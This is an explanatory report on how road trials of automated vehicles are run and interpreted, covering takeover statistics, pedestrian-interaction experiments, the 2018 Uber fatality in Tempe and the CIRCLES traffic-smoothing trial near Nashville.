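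For averages of 13 and 8 this gives 7.85 × 21 / 25 ≈ 6.6, or 7 laps with each version. If traffic also makes the underlying rate vary by about 30 per cent from lap to lap, the number of laps doubles to 14, unless the team drives the versions in pairs, which cancels part of that variation. Safety-related interventions are rarer, so comparing versions on them takes far more driving. To detect a fall from 5 to 3 per 100 km, a team would need to drive about 1,600 km, or 80 laps, with each version.

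### What the laps revealed that the benchmark missed

The two large differences are the most useful result of the test because they barely appeared on a standard benchmark. On NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on recorded scenes, the version that received the car's current action scored 90.7 and the version without it scored 90.2. On the road, the higher-scoring version needed a takeover about every 300 metres. The researchers observed that it tended to continue what the car was already doing, even when the traffic had changed. It moved off properly at 13.3 per cent of opportunities, such as a light turning green, compared with 91.5 per cent for the other version. The planner that read only the last layer also scored within a fraction of a point of its rival on the benchmark.

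One lap was enough to find faults of this size, but the smaller improvements are less certain than the published percentages suggest. As the researchers lengthened the prediction window from 1 second to 10 and then 20, the share of traffic lights that the car handled correctly rose from 76.2 to 85.7 and then 95.2 per cent. Those figures match 16, 18 and 20 lights out of 21, or 32, 36 and 40 out of 42, so the last improvement is a difference of two lights, or perhaps four.

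The results also suggest how much intervention counts vary between laps of similar models. The finished EponaX model needed 18 interventions in three laps of this loop, an average of six. The best version in each comparison needed between 5 and 9. A single model averaging seven per lap would often produce counts spread that widely, so these counts are not enough to rank those versions.

### No takeovers in 200 kilometres

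A test with no interventions also has an interval. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt rare dangerous situations from recorded drives as interactive simulations, created variations of them, and used these to train a driving policy further by reinforcement learning. The collision rate in an industrial simulator fell by 45.5 per cent. The team also drove about 200 km on real roads with no disengagements.

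If the true rate were 1.5 disengagements per 100 km, the expected number in 200 km would be three, and the probability of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Rates above 1.5 per 100 km are therefore unlikely, but the result is still compatible with one takeover every 70 km. EponaX needed 27 interventions of all kinds per 100 km, but on different roads and in a different car, so these figures cannot be used to rank the two systems.

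Zero takeovers alone also cannot show how much the further training added. Showing an improvement would require the earlier policy to drive the same distance under similar conditions and do clearly worse. If the new policy had no takeovers and the old one had five, the coin argument would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06. With six it would be 0.03. A policy that already worked fairly well might need fewer than six takeovers in 200 km, and then even a real improvement would not be significant at the 5% level. Li and colleagues report measurable improvements on the road, but with so few events, most of the evidence on collisions has to come from the simulator.

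### Eighty drives in rural Iowa

The University of Iowa used repeated laps earlier and over a longer period. Between November 2021 and May 2023, its researchers drove an automated Transit van with passengers around a loop of about 48 miles (77 km) through Iowa City and three smaller towns, on interstate, two-lane highways, town streets and a gravel road. The van ran Apollo, an open-source driving program. *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) describes how the researchers drove the whole loop in every phase and automated more of it each time.

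| Phase | New in this phase | Finished | Drives planned | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled-access highways | November 2021 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Two-lane highways and ramps | March 2022 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | Towns and traffic signals | July 2022 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | Unmarked and gravel roads | October 2022 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Radio messages from other vehicles | January 2023 | 10 | 10 |
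| 6 | Parking and the full route | May 2023 | 20 | 20 |

The team started 16 drives in the third phase but counted only 13, because three had incomplete data, according to Carney's *Phase 3 (Urban Driving)* report. In two of them the recording computer dropped frames. The researchers then set the recorder's memory buffer to "infinite", and on a later drive it overflowed and saved only 30 of the 48 miles. They later found in tests that an overflow could also reset the computer's network connections and briefly cut off the software that tracks the van's position. Saving the data to a drive attached to the computer solved the problem.

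The lost drives seem unlikely to have biased the result, because the faults were in data storage and so probably didn't affect harder drives more often. The team also used whatever data survived from all 16 drives, and its 13 counted drives made up for the three missing from the second phase.

Phases 3 and 4 can be compared using their detailed takeover counts. The distances and shares below come from adding up the individual drives in the Phase 3 report and in Carney's *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report*.

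| | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives, including those with missing data | 16 | 10 |
| Miles recorded | 751 | 481 |
| Share of miles under automation | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Takeovers chosen by the safety driver | 283 | 180 |
| Chosen takeovers per drive | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Takeovers forced by the system switching off or becoming unavailable | 3 | 1 |

Safety drivers took over about as often per drive as before, but for shorter stretches, so the share of miles that a person drove fell by two thirds, from 7.3 to 2.4 per cent. Progress is therefore clear from the share of miles but not from the number of takeovers. In the third phase, about a third of the takeovers were for parking, car parks, railway crossings and the gravel road, which the team had not planned to automate yet.

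Because season, software and map all changed between phases, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Comparing the phases at a single junction helps a little. At a left turn onto a 55 mph highway, the van's laser scanner often detected approaching cars too late. The van completed this turn under automation in 3 of 13 attempts in the third phase, 4 of 10 in the fourth and 10 of 20 in the sixth. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap as wide as the one between the third and sixth phases would arise by chance about one time in six.

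### Why an intervention is a judgement

Unlike travel time, the number of interventions depends on who is in the car, because a person decides when the car is about to do something wrong. In Iowa the researchers left that decision to the safety drivers, three of whom shared the ten drives of the fourth phase. The most common reason for a takeover in the third phase, with 31 cases, was a turn with other vehicles approaching, where the safety driver had to judge whether the van would wait or pull out. Carney writes that when the van stopped in the middle of a junction, it might eventually have cleared the junction if left alone. A more patient driver would have recorded fewer interventions with the same software.

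Traffic behind the vehicle can also affect whether the same behaviour counts as an intervention. In the third phase, the van could not turn right at a red light. When the road behind was empty, the safety driver often let it wait for green, but when cars were queuing behind, the driver sometimes took over to avoid annoying other drivers.

Teams also follow different rules about what to count. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) defines an intervention in simulation as the car overlapping with another road user, and on the road as the test driver taking over. A sensible driver takes over before contact, so a system could have a higher intervention rate on the road than in simulation without driving any worse. For the Iowa left turn, Carney did not count the turn as completed if the safety driver stopped the van and then let the automation finish.

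In the Shanghai comparisons, the intervention count missed some poor driving, because it excludes cases where the safety driver disapproves of late braking but does not take over. The version of EponaX without the current action as an input needed only 8 interventions on its lap, but the safety driver judged its braking and avoidance successful in just 48 per cent of encounters. The planner that used all 28 layers needed 9 interventions and succeeded in 76 per cent.

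Repeated junctions can inflate the intervention count. In Iowa's fourth phase, the van's route crossed itself in the town of Hills, and on several drives the van tried to turn right where it should have gone straight. It completed that junction in only 4 of 10 drives. The log lists six takeovers for problems of this kind, and correcting one part of the map might have prevented most of them.

Converting the count into a percentage adds another assumption. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), an early paper on learned steering, NVIDIA researchers charged six seconds for each intervention in their simulator, the time they thought a person would need to retake control, re-centre the car and hand back:

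autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed time) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90 per cent. If a lap of the Zhangjiang loop takes 40 minutes, the EponaX version with 63 interventions would score 84 per cent and the version with 8 would score 98 per cent. A passenger would notice a much greater difference, because the first would need help about every 38 seconds and the second every five minutes.

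A log of the circumstances of each disengagement cannot separate the effects of traffic, road type and software, because all three can change together on an ordinary drive. In a $13.4 million rural project in Ohio, students used machine learning to log every disengagement and the features present at the time, but the project drew no conclusions about cause and effect, according to TRC's *Rural ADS Project Update*.

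### California's disengagement reports

California's annual disengagement reports let journalists and researchers compare companies by driver takeovers on a larger scale than anywhere else. When Paz and colleagues wrote, 66 companies held testing permits there, three of them for driverless testing. They objected that most published reports did not relate the counts to distance or time, so a reader could not tell whether five disengagements had happened in 10 miles or 10,000. Even a rate per mile would have mixed freeways with crowded city streets, and a company could have improved its figure by choosing easier roads or more patient safety drivers.

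The reports also left out the most advanced operations. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* explains that companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits. Any takeovers in a service therefore disappeared from the statistics once it moved from testing to commercial deployment. The remaining figures came from systems still in development, on roads the companies had chosen for testing.

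The April 2026 rules ended the requirement, so the reports for the year to November 2025 are probably the last full set. California State Assembly staff call the rules the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in April 2018. Besides system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, companies must now report vehicle miles travelled and describe collisions in more detail. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law. The DMV is phasing in some of these provisions over the months after adoption.

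## Pedestrians as participants and as bystanders

Safety drivers often take over because somebody has stepped into the road, so pedestrians affect almost every measure of a road trial. The trial also measures their behaviour along with the car's, because the two react to each other. For example, a car slows when a student steps off the kerb, the student sees it slow and keeps walking, and the car stops. If the student had hesitated, the car might have driven on. The final distance between them depends on both, so researchers cannot tell from distance alone whether the car was cautious or the pedestrian was hurrying. The same is true of the stopping distances in the Tokyo roadside-unit trial.

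Some researchers control the encounter by recruiting people and telling them where to walk. In a field study in Japan, *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), an automated vehicle took exactly 8 seconds to reach the crossing point, so each of the 20 recruits faced nearly the same decision. Other researchers watch passers-by who do not know about the trial. These pedestrians behave more naturally, but the researchers cannot choose who turns up or when.

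### Distracted walkers in Linz

In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, the study with ten recruits on the Linz campus, a small remote-controlled robot followed a fixed line, like a tram. The recruits answered trivia questions on a phone while walking, and on half of their crossings they also listened to music through headphones. When someone came close to the line ahead of the robot, there was no warning in about half of the cases, chosen at random. In the others, the robot sounded a warning, the phone displayed one, or both did.

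The team recorded 224 encounters but could use only 187, mainly because other pedestrians got in the way. It dropped three more in which people or obstacles had forced the robot to stop. The results therefore overrepresent quiet moments, and the three stops may have been among the closest encounters.

People stopped to let the robot pass in 3 of 87 encounters without a warning and in 15 of 82 with one. These counts omit encounters in which people wore headphones and only the robot sounded a warning, because they could not reliably hear it. The difference is large, but the encounters involved only ten people, so a few who heeded the warnings could account for most of the 15 stops.

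When people crossed in front of the robot, the researchers calculated the time between the person leaving the robot's path and the robot reaching the same point. The average was 2.97 seconds without a warning and 3.41 seconds with one. They averaged each person's results before testing the difference, so that repeated crossings by one person didn't count as independent data, and got a p-value of 0.10. For crossings with headphones, the p-value was 0.01. The researchers suggest that people without headphones could hear the noisy robot coming even without a warning.

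The gap may be longer because the warning kept some people from crossing, rather than because those who crossed left more room. Suppose that ten people cross without a warning, eight with a gap of 3.2 seconds and two with a gap of 1.5 seconds, for an average of 2.86. If a warning makes only the two people with the shortest gaps wait, the average among those who still cross rises to 3.2, although none of them behaved differently. The warning still makes the encounters safer, because the two riskiest crossings no longer happen.

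### Playing chicken at 0.2 metres per second

A vehicle that always gives way may never get through a crowd, because people learn they can walk in front of it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. One proposed solution is a vehicle that occasionally does not give way. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested this at the University of Lincoln with 27 volunteers, who each crossed the path of a one-seat vehicle 20 times.

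The vehicle's program comes from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. In a simplified version, giving way costs t seconds and a collision is as bad as losing c seconds. If the other side pushes on with probability p, pushing on costs p × c seconds on average. This equals the cost of giving way when

p = t / c

If giving way means losing one second and a collision is as bad as losing 100, each side should push on once in a hundred times. If a collision is only as bad as losing 3 seconds, each should push on one time in three. The full model repeats the choice as the two approach each other, and both become more likely to give way as the distance shrinks.

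Soni and Fox programmed the vehicle to treat a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds, but the volunteers' behaviour best fitted a value of 3 seconds. The researchers offer several explanations for such a low value. The vehicle could not exceed 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace, so a collision would hardly have hurt. The volunteers also knew that a person on board could stop it. Finally, the model counts coming uncomfortably close as a collision, so the 3 seconds may partly reflect dislike of a near miss.

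The safety arrangements influenced how the volunteers behaved. Ordinary software would have stopped the vehicle for anyone in its way, so the team hid pedestrians from its obstacle detection. As a safeguard, an operator on board held down a handle that cut the motors when released. The operator made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. Each time, the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the operator and said they would have been less aggressive without the safeguard.

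Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts, but this figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. This produced many close conflicts, which were needed for the model, but also pushed the result towards an even split.

### The Chemnitz shuttle

In July and August 2026, researchers from the technical universities of Chemnitz and Berlin tested pedestrians' reactions to a shuttle on a Chemnitz campus. According to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, they simulated three modes: automated, driven by a person on board, and driven by a person elsewhere. Participants rated the encounters as generally safe and comfortable. At higher speeds, these ratings fell slightly, but participants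 found the encounters more efficient. The mode made no significant difference, which could mean that people do not mind who is driving, or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

Another study varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both strongly affected the ratings, so two vehicles that always stop for pedestrians may make very different impressions. These findings are preliminary, and ratings of how safe an encounter felt do not measure how close it came to a collision.

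### Passers-by and a car with no visible driver

Some researchers hide the driver to see how people react to a driverless car without the risks of using one. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at Stanford University dressed a driver as a car seat. The driver could see through the fabric and steer with the bottom of the wheel. The team added fake sensors and a sticker reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", and the car then encountered 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle on campus. Because a person was driving, the team could stage faults. On one day the car approached faster, stopped later and briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Encounters went smoothly except when the car moved into the crosswalk in this way.

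The largest of these trials took place on the University of Nottingham campus, which has a speed limit of 20 miles per hour. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, filmed 520 pedestrians meeting an electric Nissan with a hidden driver. The car had either no display or one of three that showed what it was about to do, such as a face that smiled when the car gave way. Only four people crossed behind the car. In every condition, more than 80 per cent of pedestrians kept their walking speed.

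Pedestrians had little reason to go around the car, because it gave way to everyone who wanted to cross and three of the four crossing points were marked crosswalks. The researchers also started their analysis only when somebody appeared to want to cross, so the video data exclude people who saw the car early and chose another route. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, six crossed behind the car, went another way or changed their minds.

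| Trial | People | What the vehicle did | Crossed in front of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linz, without warnings | 10 recruits | Followed a fixed line | 84 of 87 encounters |
| Soni and Fox | 27 recruits | Sometimes refused to give way | 57% of conflicts |
| Large and colleagues | 520 passers-by | Always gave way | All but 4 people who crossed |

The results for the Linz recruits and the Nottingham passers-by look almost identical, while those for the two groups of recruits differ greatly. The vehicle's behaviour and the experimenters' procedure probably explain more of these differences than recruitment does. In virtual reality, where nobody can get hurt, people crossed in front of a car in 82 per cent of 263 attempts (*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, 2019). To measure the effect of recruitment, a team would have to drive the same car in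 the same way past recruits and passers-by at the same crossing.

Passers-by did some things that a recruit following instructions would be unlikely to do. In Nottingham, people stopped in the road to photograph the car, and 63 of the 520 people gestured to it, mostly to say thank you. Some may have been thanking a driver they assumed was there. Of the 64 people who answered the survey, 33 believed the car was driving itself, 20 were unsure and 11 did not believe it. One group of students had walked up to the car and seen the driver's arms.

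Hidden-driver trials show how people behave around a car that seems driverless, but not whether an automated system would have detected them or stopped in time.

### Instructions and novelty

Instructions can change how people behave before they see the vehicle. The Lincoln volunteers read that the vehicle might try to pass in front of them, and that if they were in danger, a person on board would intervene and they would count as "dead". They also had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. These instructions made the game clear, but people crossing a street don't receive them.

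Even a general announcement of a test can affect how people respond to it. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that telling people about an automated-vehicle test tainted the results because people then expected to see something special, according to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*.

A team can measure the effect of an instruction by giving it to only some of the participants. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) describes a design that needs fewer participants. Cyclists rode past a car four times without being told that it might be driverless, then four times after being told. Researchers cannot reverse this order, so practice may explain part of any difference.

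Novelty also affects the results. Pedestrians in Nottingham took 8.5 seconds on average to cross in front of the car with the smiling face and 7.6 seconds when it had no display. Large and colleagues attribute the longer crossings to curiosity, which they expect to fade. Longer crossings would lengthen the car's journey in a timed trial, so a system tested in its first week on campus would look slower than it would a year later.

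As people get used to a car, they could also slow it down. If they learn that it always stops, more of them will step out in front of it, which is the freezing robot problem again. A three-day trial can capture the photographs and the waving, but not the habits that people form later. Large and colleagues cite earlier trials in which passers-by teased a seemingly driverless car to test its sensors, so people may start learning this early.

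### From walking pace to road speed

Speed caps protect participants but make the decision to cross much easier. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. The table shows how far a vehicle travels in that time.

| Speed | Where it applied | Distance in 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | Lincoln vehicle | 0.5 m |
| 8 km/h | Hidden-driver car in a closed Japanese car park | 6 m |
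| 20 mph | Limit on the Nottingham campus | 22 m |
| 45 mph | Road in Tempe, Arizona, where a test vehicle killed a pedestrian | 50 m |

The Japanese limit comes from *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), in which the car averaged about 4 km/h. A pedestrian who misjudges the gap at that speed can step back, but at 45 miles per hour the pedestrian has to judge the speed of a car 50 metres away, and a mistake can be fatal.

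Some patterns probably carry over. The Lincoln volunteers gave way more often as they got closer to the vehicle, as the model predicts, and the researchers had seen similar behaviour in virtual reality, where the movements were more realistic. The numbers are much less likely to carry over. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey in which 589 people in China watched videos of approaching vehicles and were more inclined to wait when a vehicle was faster or closer. It also summarises a virtual-reality experiment in Leeds, in which the time gap and whether the vehicle gave way mattered most. Results in seconds may therefore transfer better than results in metres, but a team should still test at two or three speeds before extrapolating to a higher one.

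### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car, and she had not agreed to take part in any trial. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

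| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle, soon predicting that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised an imminent collision and suppressed braking for one second |
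| 0.2 s | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The safety driver began to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and it relied on the safety driver to respond in an emergency. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it was too late.

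The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked its video recordings of drivers.

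Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers reported routinely meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks. Those trips could have exposed the weakness only if Uber had examined how the software handled each of those people. Counting interventions would not have been enough, because a safety driver who is watching television may miss a moment when one is needed.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the systems might send the brakes conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its newer software also avoided the crash. Both companies were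 assessing their own products, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. In a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it, which supports Volvo's result.

### Permits, safety drivers and consent

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and have experts assess each application, which would have to include a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive safety drivers. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make its voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory.

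Such a plan is a step towards a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like a trial result, it applies only to the operating conditions it covers.

Rules differ on who can approve self-driving vehicles. California's 2026 rules require a permit and specify what a safety driver must monitor. In London, the national government permits testing, and the city's transport authority, Transport for London, has no role in that decision, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The government does need Transport for London's consent to permit a passenger service, but Transport for London had not published guidance on how it would decide when the committee reported in October 2026. The committee also doubted that the findings of safety studies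 from American cities would apply to London's roads.

None of these permits requires testers to get pedestrians' consent. University ethics committees come closer to requiring it, since they review what researchers do to the public, but they can approve deception. At Stanford, interviewers explained the trial afterwards to people who agreed to stop, and the team published footage only of those who consented. In Nottingham, researchers stood at the crossings in high-visibility jackets and offered a survey, but would not reveal whether the car was driverless. Asking everyone beforehand would have given them a choice, but it would also have prevented the natural behaviour that the researchers wanted to observe.

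### How safeguards change the data

Every safeguard changes the encounter or hides part of it, and teams can often record something that helps with the interpretation.

| Safeguard | Effect on the data | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed cap | People accept smaller gaps because a mistake costs less | Repeat the trial at several permitted speeds |
| Person in the driver's seat | Pedestrians may look to that person for a signal | Ask pedestrians what they saw |
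| Emergency stop that participants know about | Some take risks to test it | Ask them afterwards and report those runs separately |
| Separate emergency braking system | A stop may not be the tested system's work | Log which system braked |

In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), researchers kept a backup driver in the seat for safety but hid that person behind the sun visor, so pedestrians saw little sign that the car had a driver.

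Early braking by a safety driver is harder to correct for. Suppose a car meets ten pedestrians. In eight encounters it stops by itself 4 metres away. In the other two it would have stopped only 1 metre away, but the safety driver brakes first and it stops at 6 metres. Without the driver, the average would have been 3.4 metres. The recorded average is 4.4 metres, and leaving out the two interventions gives 4.0 metres. Both figures make the system look better than it is, because the driver steps in when it performs worst.

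The team can keep the software running after the takeover and record when it would have braked. The team can then use the car's speed and the pedestrian's position to calculate where the car would have stopped. This works well for the first moments after the takeover. The estimate becomes less reliable later because the pedestrian has seen the car slow down. They may have walked on, but might have jumped back if the car had kept coming.

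## Trials that last days or months in live traffic

In November 2022, researchers sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour near Nashville, Tennessee, to test whether a few cars could smooth the driving of everyone behind them. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities working with carmakers including Nissan, General Motors and Toyota, ran the trial. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet covered 22,752 recorded miles in 1,022 hours over five days. Because the trial lasted five mornings, it gives only a rough idea of how much fuel the cars saved.

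The consortium wanted to reduce stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, one driver slows a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and cars farther back eventually stop even though nothing blocks the road. The wave travels backwards through the traffic, and every car that stops and speeds up again burns extra fuel. The consortium aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). The consortium's cars controlled only their own speed while a person steered, so they were not automated driving systems as SAE International defines them.

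### One car on a ring road

The idea came from a much smaller experiment. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes 22 cars driving in a single-lane circle. One was a University of Arizona test car that could control its own speed. The researchers asked the other drivers to drive safely and try to close any gap that opened in front of them. They tracked the cars on video and measured each one's fuel consumption.

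The survey *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a test in which a traffic wave formed while people were driving, faded when the test car began to control its speed, and returned when control was switched off. This on/off design is strong because it compares the same drivers and cars within minutes, so neither the weather nor a different mix of drivers can explain why the wave faded and returned.

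The test car's job was also easier on the ring than it would be on a motorway. No other car could overtake it, cut into the gap in front of it or join from a ramp, and the wave came back to it on every lap, whereas a motorway wave passes each car once.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a test of one controlled Toyota on Interstate 24, the motorway the consortium later used for its large test. Speed variance over the 1.4 km behind the car was 50 per cent lower than in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and the oscillations reappeared at around 600 metres. The test used the traffic ahead as its baseline instead of an "off" condition, which makes the comparison weaker than on the ring, since a wave can also shrink by itself when it reaches an easier stretch of road.

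### Feeding 100 cars into the rush hour

Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) explain in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* why the team split its fleet between two routes that overlapped where it most needed the cars. The team first planned to send the whole fleet round one loop of about 34 minutes, which would have put about 176 extra cars an hour through the traffic lights at each end. At one of those lights, 355 vehicles an hour were already turning left, so the trial would have increased left turns by about half and might have caused a queue back onto the motorway.

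The consortium trained 170 drivers. They arrived by 5.30, and the first cars left at 6.00 so that most could be on the road by 7.30. Each driver kept to an assigned lane and drove loops until they wanted a break, then handed the car to a fresh driver at the headquarters.

Well below 100 cars were working at once. Nice and colleagues counted at most 58 controlling their speed in the inbound traffic at the same time, because the others were driving back out, turning round or under manual control. On the Friday, a car from the fleet passed any given point about every 22 seconds, so the fleet made up 2.7 to 3.6 per cent of the traffic in the three lanes it used.

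The ring had a similar share, about one car in 20, but the fleet cars on the motorway were much farther apart. If the fleet was spread evenly over three lanes, one fleet car passed in each lane every 66 seconds. At 10 metres per second, those cars were 660 metres apart, slightly more than the distance at which the waves reappeared behind the single Toyota.

### Five mornings, several versions

A central server estimated the traffic ahead from the fleet's own reports and from commercial speed data that were about three minutes old. It sent each car a target speed. In the Nissans, which made up 97 of the 100 cars, a neural network trained in simulation chose the cruise-control settings, and a small computer entered them by simulating button presses electronically. Drivers switched the system on once they were safely in their lane heading for Nashville.

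The schedule in Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) shows that the fleet did different things on different mornings.

| Morning | Main fleet | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 November | More than 80 cars on ordinary adaptive cruise control | Several faults in five cars testing the learned controller |
| Tuesday 15 November | Off the road; eight cars tested the learned controller | Bad weather |
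| Wednesday 16 November | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Server offline for about 10 minutes; some outbound cars treated as inbound |
| Thursday 17 November | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday 18 November | 100 cars with the learned controller | None listed |

The team corrected faults overnight, which was sensible engineering but makes the week harder to evaluate. For example, the software inferred a car's direction from successive satellite position readings. In standing traffic, small position errors could make an inbound car seem to be heading the other way, so the software could withhold control in the jams it was meant to smooth. The team replaced this method during the week. The three mornings with the learned controller therefore tested three somewhat different systems, and only Friday's, which used the final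 version, had no listed fault.

Drivers' use of the controllers also rose, from 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday to 78 per cent on Thursday, according to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They attribute the rise to drivers' growing comfort and more reliable traffic information, although Jang and colleagues list slow or missing server responses on that same Thursday. A one-day trial would have measured the fleet while many drivers were still wary of the controllers.

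### How the cameras saw everyone else

The consortium chose this road because 276 cameras on tall poles film a 4.2-mile stretch of it. Software turned the video into about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, including tracks of vehicles that were not part of the test. The average track covered only 311 metres, because the system lost vehicles under bridges and between groups of cameras.

The researchers had measured fuel use in every car on the ring, but on the motorway they had to estimate it from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. Lee and colleagues' simplified fuel models came within 4 per cent of a more detailed simulation on flat roads, and the consortium later checked its models against real vehicles on rollers. An error in the fuel burned during hard acceleration would still distort a comparison of traffic with and without smoothing, because smoothing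 works by removing that acceleration, whereas an error that affects all driving equally would cancel out.

### The estimated effects

Jang and colleagues compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest car with its controller engaged, using data from 7 to 9 a.m., Wednesday to Friday. They chose this method because nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without the fleet, and days differ too much to compare. Average speed, the spread of speeds and estimated fuel use all rose with distance behind the controlled car.

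For one hour on Friday they also calculated the determinant of a variance matrix to measure how widely speeds and accelerations varied in slower traffic. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car, 29 per cent lower than the 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. Because the determinant grows with the square of the area that the data cover, the area itself was about 16 per cent smaller for the closer vehicles.

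These results have no uncertainty interval. Each 50-metre step in distance has more than 2.5 million data points, but an average track contains 440 points, so this is equivalent to about 5,700 tracks, all from the same three mornings.

Distance from a controlled car is also not random, because it depends on traffic speed. With one controlled car every 22 seconds across all lanes, the average spacing is 220 metres when traffic moves at 10 metres per second and 660 metres when it moves at 30. Vehicles far from any controlled car will therefore mostly be in fast traffic, even if the controllers have no effect. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower speeds near the controlled cars to those cars holding back to open gaps. Both explanations could be partly right.

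Fuel estimates have a related problem because the models estimate consumption per second. Suppose a car burns 0.8 grams per second at 10 metres per second and 1.2 grams per second at 20. It then uses 80 grams per kilometre at the lower speed and 60 at the higher. Lower consumption per second behind the controlled cars therefore does not show that any journey used less fuel.

The smaller spread of speeds is better evidence of smoothing, since spacing alone does not obviously narrow the spread. But drivers decided when to switch the system on, and if they preferred to do so in calm traffic, the traffic behind them would have been calmer anyway.

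Lee and colleagues mapped fuel use per distance, which avoids the problem with fuel per second, and described individual episodes. At about 7 a.m. on Wednesday, a wave shrank as it passed two cars with active controllers, grew past four with inactive ones, and shrank again at several active ones. This resembles the on/off sequence on the ring, although the researchers call it an anecdote. Later that morning, an area of high fuel use coincided with a cluster of inactive controllers. The inactive controllers may have let a jam grow, or drivers may have switched them off because of it.

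Neither paper gives an overall percentage for fuel saved on the road. The 9.1 per cent figure in Jang and colleagues' paper comes from a simulation in which 4 per cent of the vehicles used the controller.

### Why five mornings are five observations

All vehicles on the road on a given morning share the same weather, demand and accidents. A crash that closes a lane at 7.10 slows thousands of them at once. The 600,000 tracks describe that morning very precisely but don't show how much mornings differ. Days therefore take the place that cars had in the earlier formula for claims about a vehicle model.

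*Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) uses data from the same cameras and lists average speeds for six weekdays shortly after the test. The speeds ranged from 27.3 to 38.5 miles per hour, with a standard deviation of 5.1 miles per hour, or 16 per cent of the average. Matching days of the week would not have removed the variation, because the two Tuesdays averaged 36.6 and 27.3 miles per hour.

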